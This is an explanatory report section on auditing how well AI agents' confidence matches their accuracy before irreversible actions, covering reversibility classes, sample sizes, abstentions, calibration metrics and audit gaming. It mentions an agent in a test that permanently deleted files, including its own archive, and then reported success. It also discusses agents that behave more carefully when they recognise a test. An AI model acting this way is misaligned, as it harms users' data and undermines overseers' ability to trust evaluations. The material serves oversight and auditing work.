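These documents describe the right considerations but leave the model to judge when it is sure enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that the *Model Spec* ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much. If a correct answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0, a wrong answer could be worth −0.01 or −1,000, so the ranking would fit a confidence threshold for answering of 1% or 99.9%.

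## How could calibration at rare, irreversible decisions be audited?

Whether developers train an agent to be cautious or gate its actions externally, somebody has to check that it is right as often as it claims when it is about to take an irreversible action. An auditor needs to know which decisions had high stakes, have enough of them to measure a small error rate, and know the right answer in each case, including those in which the agent held back.

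### Labelling the stakes first

As with any stakes-weighted score, auditors have to set the stakes before they know the outcomes. They should label each action when the agent proposes it, without relying on the agent's own description of it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposed a scheme for one part of the label. Its five Reversibility Classes describe what happens if an agent's tool call succeeds as requested. The last column shows how many tools in the paper's draft registry fall into each class.

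| Class | Can the action be undone? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly, by the agent itself | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
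| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone | 115 |

A change is R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message to a customer is therefore R4, even if the agent can delete it afterwards. Unclassified tools start at R4.

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP tools can carry built-in hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. The hint-based class was stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. If agents had to ask permission to use tools classed R2 or higher, relying on the hints would let them use 20 tools without asking that would require permission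 under the registry's classes.

The registry's labels may be wrong too. Sufi reviewed a sample and classified 148 tools. His class matched the registry's for only 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. His review was not independent, because he mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, and AI had also helped to draft the registry. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An audit should rely on such labels only if several people working separately can agree on them.

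A label for a tool can also be too broad, because the same action may be reversible in one place and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. Undoing an action can also do harm. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy erased whatever a colleague had written since. The label should therefore describe the particular action and its circumstances, including whether anyone has tested the recovery.

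Reversibility is also different from severity. Sending an email with a typo is irreversible but nearly harmless, while an agent that shuts down a hospital's booking system for an hour may do serious harm even if it can restart the system perfectly. *L* determines how much a decision should count in the audit. Reversibility helps determine *L*, but the audit should not treat the two as interchangeable.

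People's reactions may not reliably distinguish high-stakes decisions from low-stakes ones. In a study of students using an agent, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that the task framed as having the highest stakes drew about the same response as low-stakes tasks. Students trusted the agent less and wanted more confirmation on a task whose effects were harder to undo and visible to others. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature changed the students' responses.

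Severity labels can come from outside the agent's logs. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) graded 177,436 public agent tools using O\*NET, a US database that rates how consequential the decisions in each occupation are. These ratings exist before any outcome, but they describe the job a tool supports rather than what an agent does with the tool in a given case. An auditor could use them as a first guess and adjust for the amount of money or data at risk.

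### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose a user needs 99.9% confidence before an action, so that failures must stay below 0.1%. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions without a failure, the highest failure rate *f* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *f* ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 decisions with no failures. If irreversible decisions make up 0.5% of an agent's steps, the auditor has to wait for 600,000 steps.

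| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free decisions needed | Steps, if 0.5% are irreversible | Steps, if 0.8% are irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 60,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 600,000 | 374,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6.0 million | 3.7 million |

With one failure, the middle row requires about 4,740 decisions, and with two, about 6,300. Good agents will often fail a test that allows no failures through bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of making 2,995 decisions without a failure.

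These figures also assume that errors are independent. If the decisions come in groups of ten from the same user, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 decisions carry about as much information as 810 independent ones.

The last column of the table uses a measured share of irreversible calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those almost 8,000 calls would be more than enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% if somebody knew that all of them were right. But privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the calls by hand, and they could not link separate calls into whole tasks. A large developer may therefore have plenty of irreversible decisions without knowing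 whether they were right, while a business whose agent makes 1,000 calls a day would need about a year just to collect enough of them.

The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because small labelling errors can greatly distort estimates of how often rare actions occur. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would report 0.8% when the true share was 0.34%, and more than 60% of the actions it flagged would be reversible. Anthropic also notes that its sample covers one provider, gives extra weight to tasks with many steps, and may include simulated actions.

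The share of actions that are irreversible may rise as agents do more. Stein estimates that tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. His usage figures come from downloads, so they don't show how often agents called the tools. Many changes are also easy to undo.

### Finding more high-stakes cases

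Auditors can learn more from a log by sampling its irreversible decisions at a higher rate than its other steps. Suppose a log has one million steps, of which 5,000 are irreversible, and reviewers have time to check 4,000. A random sample of that size would include about 20 irreversible decisions. The auditor could instead draw 3,000 at random from the irreversible decisions and 1,000 from the rest.

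The results within each level need no correction. To recover the overall average, the auditor weights each decision by the number it represents, about 1.67 (5,000/3,000) if it is irreversible and 995 if it is routine. The average becomes less precise because each routine error counts 995 times.

This method depends on accurate labels. If someone has labelled an irreversible deletion as routine, reviewers have a 1 in 995 chance of seeing it, and if they do, it counts as 995 such deletions. The audit will usually miss such errors and occasionally overstate them greatly. Adding every case that led to a complaint would bias the estimate in a different way, because complaints depend on the outcome. Those cases are useful for finding faults but should stay out of the calibration estimate.

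Auditors can also write pairs of cases that differ only in their stakes, as DelegationBench tried to do. For example, an agent might see the same evidence for deleting a folder, once with a tested backup and once without. The agent's willingness to act should change between the two cases, but its stated probability that the user wants the deletion should not.

But invented cases can make a calibrated agent look badly overconfident. Suppose 1% of real deletion requests are mistakes that the agent cannot detect. It is calibrated if it states 99% confidence each time. If half the requests in a test are such mistakes, the same agent will still state 99% but be right only half the time. Auditors can correct for this by reweighting the test cases if they know how common mistaken requests are in real use, but they often don't.

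A failure in a constructed test is weak evidence of how often that failure happens in real use. In one task by Liu and colleagues, the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents directory. Gemini 3 Flash followed them all, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. This proves that the failure can happen, but real users may almost never give such an instruction.

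In a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, an agent can actually carry out a deletion, and auditors can then restore the copy and repeat the test. This can produce thousands of decisions, but 3,000 runs of ten scenarios are much closer to ten independent cases than to 3,000. A sandbox also tends to leave out the complications of real work, such as a colleague having used the "temporary" folder for something else.

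An auditor can replay recorded runs, from real or simulated settings, to see when a rule would have paused the agent, but a recording can't show what the agent or its user would have done after the pause. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded benchmark runs to compare different rules. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. A rule that became stricter about sending data out after the agent had read something would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Its whole advantage depended on treating web pages as a possible source of exposure.

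### When the agent didn't act

When an agent abstains, we may never learn whether acting would have been right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and more data with the same gap can't solve it.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 deletions, carries out 800 and gets 792 of those right, or 99%. Deleting would have been right in anywhere from 79.2% of the 1,000 cases, if all 200 deletions it declined would have been mistakes, to 99.2%, if none would have been. The log alone can't narrow this range, so it can't show whether the agent is too cautious, or whether the 60% confidence it stated before declining a deletion was accurate.

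*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data. It shows that an evaluator can estimate how well a classifier would have scored without the option to abstain if two conditions hold. First, among cases that look the same to the evaluator, abstaining must be unrelated to how well the hidden prediction would have scored. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of an answer. An agent with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition because it always abstains on the same kinds of case, and its hidden answers on those cases could be arbitrarily bad.

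The first condition can fail when people are involved. A classifier abstains without access to the right answer, but a manager who blocks an agent's payment may know something about the supplier that isn't in the log. A similar problem affects runs that a monitor cuts short and medical predictions that help cause their own outcomes.

Expert review, such as asking the database's owner, is usually the safest way to fill in the missing answers. Reviewers should see what the agent could have known, plus any facts that emerged later, but not its confidence or its decision, which might sway them. The reviewers' own mistakes can outnumber the agent's. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, they will report about 30 false errors in 3,000 decisions, while an agent at the 0.1% limit would make only three real ones. A second reviewer can recheck everything marked as an error, but finding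 errors the first reviewer missed is much more work because they could be anywhere among the other decisions.

Simulation works best for technical questions. Auditors can carry out the withheld deletion on a copy of the system and see which programs stop working. They can't learn from the copy whether the user wanted those programs, or whether a regulator would have asked for the data next year.

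Auditors could also have the system carry out a random sample of the actions an agent withheld, as in the scoring method described earlier. Suppose the agent abstains 1,000 times and the system carries out 50 of those actions. If 40 turn out to be right, about 80% of the abstentions were unnecessary in hindsight, give or take 11 percentage points. This method gives real outcomes without relying on a reviewer's opinion, but it is acceptable only if someone can undo the mistakes and the user has agreed to the experiment.

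Irreversible decisions must have zero chance of release, which seriously limits any audit of them. Results from reversible cases carry over only if the agent is equally well calibrated on both, which is what the audit is supposed to test. A developer can sometimes work around this limitation by making an action temporarily reversible, for example by holding a payment for a day or hiding a database before erasing it. Waghmare and Sufi likewise reclassify a private file edit as R1 if the system confirms before the edit that a saved copy exists, but a copy cannot make a message reversible once someone has read it.

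When an agent's confidence determines whether it continues, it also determines which of the agent's estimates an auditor sees. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off this confidence-based control during evaluation or correcting for the selection it causes. For irreversible actions, auditors should turn the control off only in a sandbox.

### What the report should contain

As in the earlier thousand-decision example, a routine error does 1 unit of harm and an irreversible error does 10,000. Suppose the reviewers of the one-million-step log find the following.

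| | Routine | Irreversible | All, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the log | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Abstention rate | 2% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Errors among reviewed actions | 8 of 980 | 60 of 2,400 | – |
| Average stated probability | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Frequency of being right | 99.2% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 95% interval | 98.4% to 99.6% | 96.8% to 98.1% | 98.4% to 99.6% |
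| Estimated harm in the whole log | 7,960 | 1,000,000 | 1,007,960 |

The second-to-last column shows that the agent makes two and a half times as many irreversible errors as it claims, and the interval rules out chance as the explanation. The average in the last column would reassure most readers because it obscures this gap. The same interval puts the irreversible part of the harm anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3 million, so the harm estimate is less exact than it looks. A full total would also include the gains lost by abstaining, with a range for cases where nobody knows whether acting would have been right.

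The abstention rates are necessary because an agent can keep its error rate low by doing very little. The report should also give the signed gap between stated and observed frequency. In Lin and colleagues' document-search experiment, the signed gaps clearly showed a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence that unsigned measures missed. They had also left out groups with fewer than 30 estimates, which removed the last two steps, where overconfidence was greatest. High-stakes groups will often be this small, so auditors should publish results for them with group sizes and wide intervals instead of dropping them.

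ECE also tends to be too high for small groups of decisions, because it counts chance differences as errors. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of estimates at each step as their real agent. The ECE at its worst step was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE, and the central 95% of simulations included ratios as high as 5.0. Only one of the five real forecasting methods they tested exceeded that range. An auditor who finds that ECE is three times as high for irreversible decisions should therefore run the same kind of simulation before blaming the agent.

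Lin and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole trajectories, because all the estimates from one task share its outcome. When they had also fitted a correction to the agent's confidence, they refitted it in every resample, which roughly doubled the width of the interval. Resampling doesn't work if the agent made no errors, because every resample will have none either and the interval will have zero width. The 3/n rule is better in that case.

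### Which measures can an auditor estimate?

If every user has the same threshold, the auditor can check how often the agent is right when it acts. A developer with many users needs a measure that protects people with different thresholds, but some of the measures with the best guarantees are impossible to estimate from a sample.

Calibration error is hard to measure from a sample when forecasts never repeat. If an agent states 98.13% once and 98.14% once, each number has a single outcome, so with hindsight a user could have made a perfect choice both times. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that, for this reason, the calibration decision loss, the worst loss over all possible decisions, can stay well above zero in a sample of any size, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. ECE without grouping has the same problem.

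*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes the cutoff calibration error. To compute it, one adds up *y* − *p* (outcome minus stated probability) for the forecasts in each possible range of stated probabilities, then divides each sum by the total number of forecasts. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result. A small value guarantees that no user could gain much by moving the threshold at which they act. The error in estimating it from *n* forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

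This guarantee is weak for rarely used forecasts, because the calibration gap within a range of forecasts can be as large as the cutoff error divided by the share of forecasts in that range. If the cutoff error is only 0.001 but just 0.5% of forecasts fall in the top range, the agent could be overconfident there by 20 percentage points. Auditors should therefore compute the measure separately for high-stakes decisions. The general guarantee is also loose. For 3,000 decisions, it allows an estimation error of about 0.41, which makes it useless for an agent that needs 99.9% confidence, though typical errors would be far smaller.

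*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, November 2025) shows more generally that whether such measures are practical depends on which corrections a user could have applied to the forecasts. A modest sample is enough if the user could only have moved a threshold, or could have acted in a limited number of separate ranges of confidence. Allowing separate ranges would catch the earlier example of an agent that was always right when it stated 91% but too often wrong when it stated 97%, which no single threshold can fix. But if the user could have applied any correction that changes gradually, no finite sample is enough.

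They also support isotonic regression, a common way of repairing forecasts that replaces stated probabilities with observed frequencies while keeping them in the same order. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the repaired forecasts serve every user with bounded losses about as well as the best order-preserving correction for that user.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask the user to round the forecasts before acting on them. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), then limits the loss from every possible correction.

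| Measure | Whom a low value protects | Estimation error with *T* decisions, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Everyone who trusts the forecasts | Does not shrink |
| ECE with groups chosen to suit *T* | Everyone who rounds forecasts to the groups | 1/∛T |
| Cutoff calibration error | Users who could only have moved a threshold | 1/√T |
| SCDL | Everyone who rounds forecasts as the method specifies | 1/√T |

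With 3,000 decisions, 1/∛T is about 0.07 and 1/√T is about 0.02. The improvement is useful for ordinary decisions, but rounding is a problem near certainty. If SCDL is 0.02, the method rounds forecasts to multiples of 1/64. A stated 99.9% then becomes 100% about 94% of the time and 98.4% otherwise, so the user can no longer meaningfully apply a 99.9% threshold. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents another measure meant to be both easy to estimate and useful for decisions. With any measure, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% still requires about 3,000 good decisions.

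### Gaming the audit

A developer can improve an audit's result without improving the agent by labeling dangerous actions as routine, choosing how to group cases after seeing the errors, or adding easy cases to the high-stakes level. Auditors can prevent much of this by fixing the labels, groups and thresholds in advance and sampling the cases themselves.

Repeated attempts at an audit are harder to notice. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 decisions without an error. If a developer tests 14 slightly different versions, each with that failure rate and on fresh cases, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The audit report should therefore list every version the developer tested. Reusing the same cases would cause a different problem, because the developer could train the agent on them.

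The agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Suppose it recognises 60% of the test cases and makes no errors on those, but is wrong on 1% of the rest, the same rate as in real use. The audit would report a failure rate of 0.4%. Adding more test cases would reduce the margin of error around that figure but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 1%.

Using realistic cases and removing obvious signs of a test both help, but auditors can't be sure they have removed every sign. They can compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour on similar decisions in real use. If it abstains from 20% of deletions in the sandbox and 5% in real use, and the cases are otherwise alike, the sandbox results are a poor guide to its real behaviour. Reviewing real decisions afterwards is the best protection, because the agent made them before anyone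 had selected them for the audit.

### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. These duties are taking effect in stages. Article 15 doesn't prescribe calibration or weighting by stakes, so a provider might comply by reporting average accuracy. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends largely on its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a coding agent that can erase a company's records may fall outside the category.

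Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could cover calibration at high stakes if a developer includes it in its safety commitments. Otherwise, an auditor might confirm that the developer followed its own procedures without comparing the model's confidence with its results.
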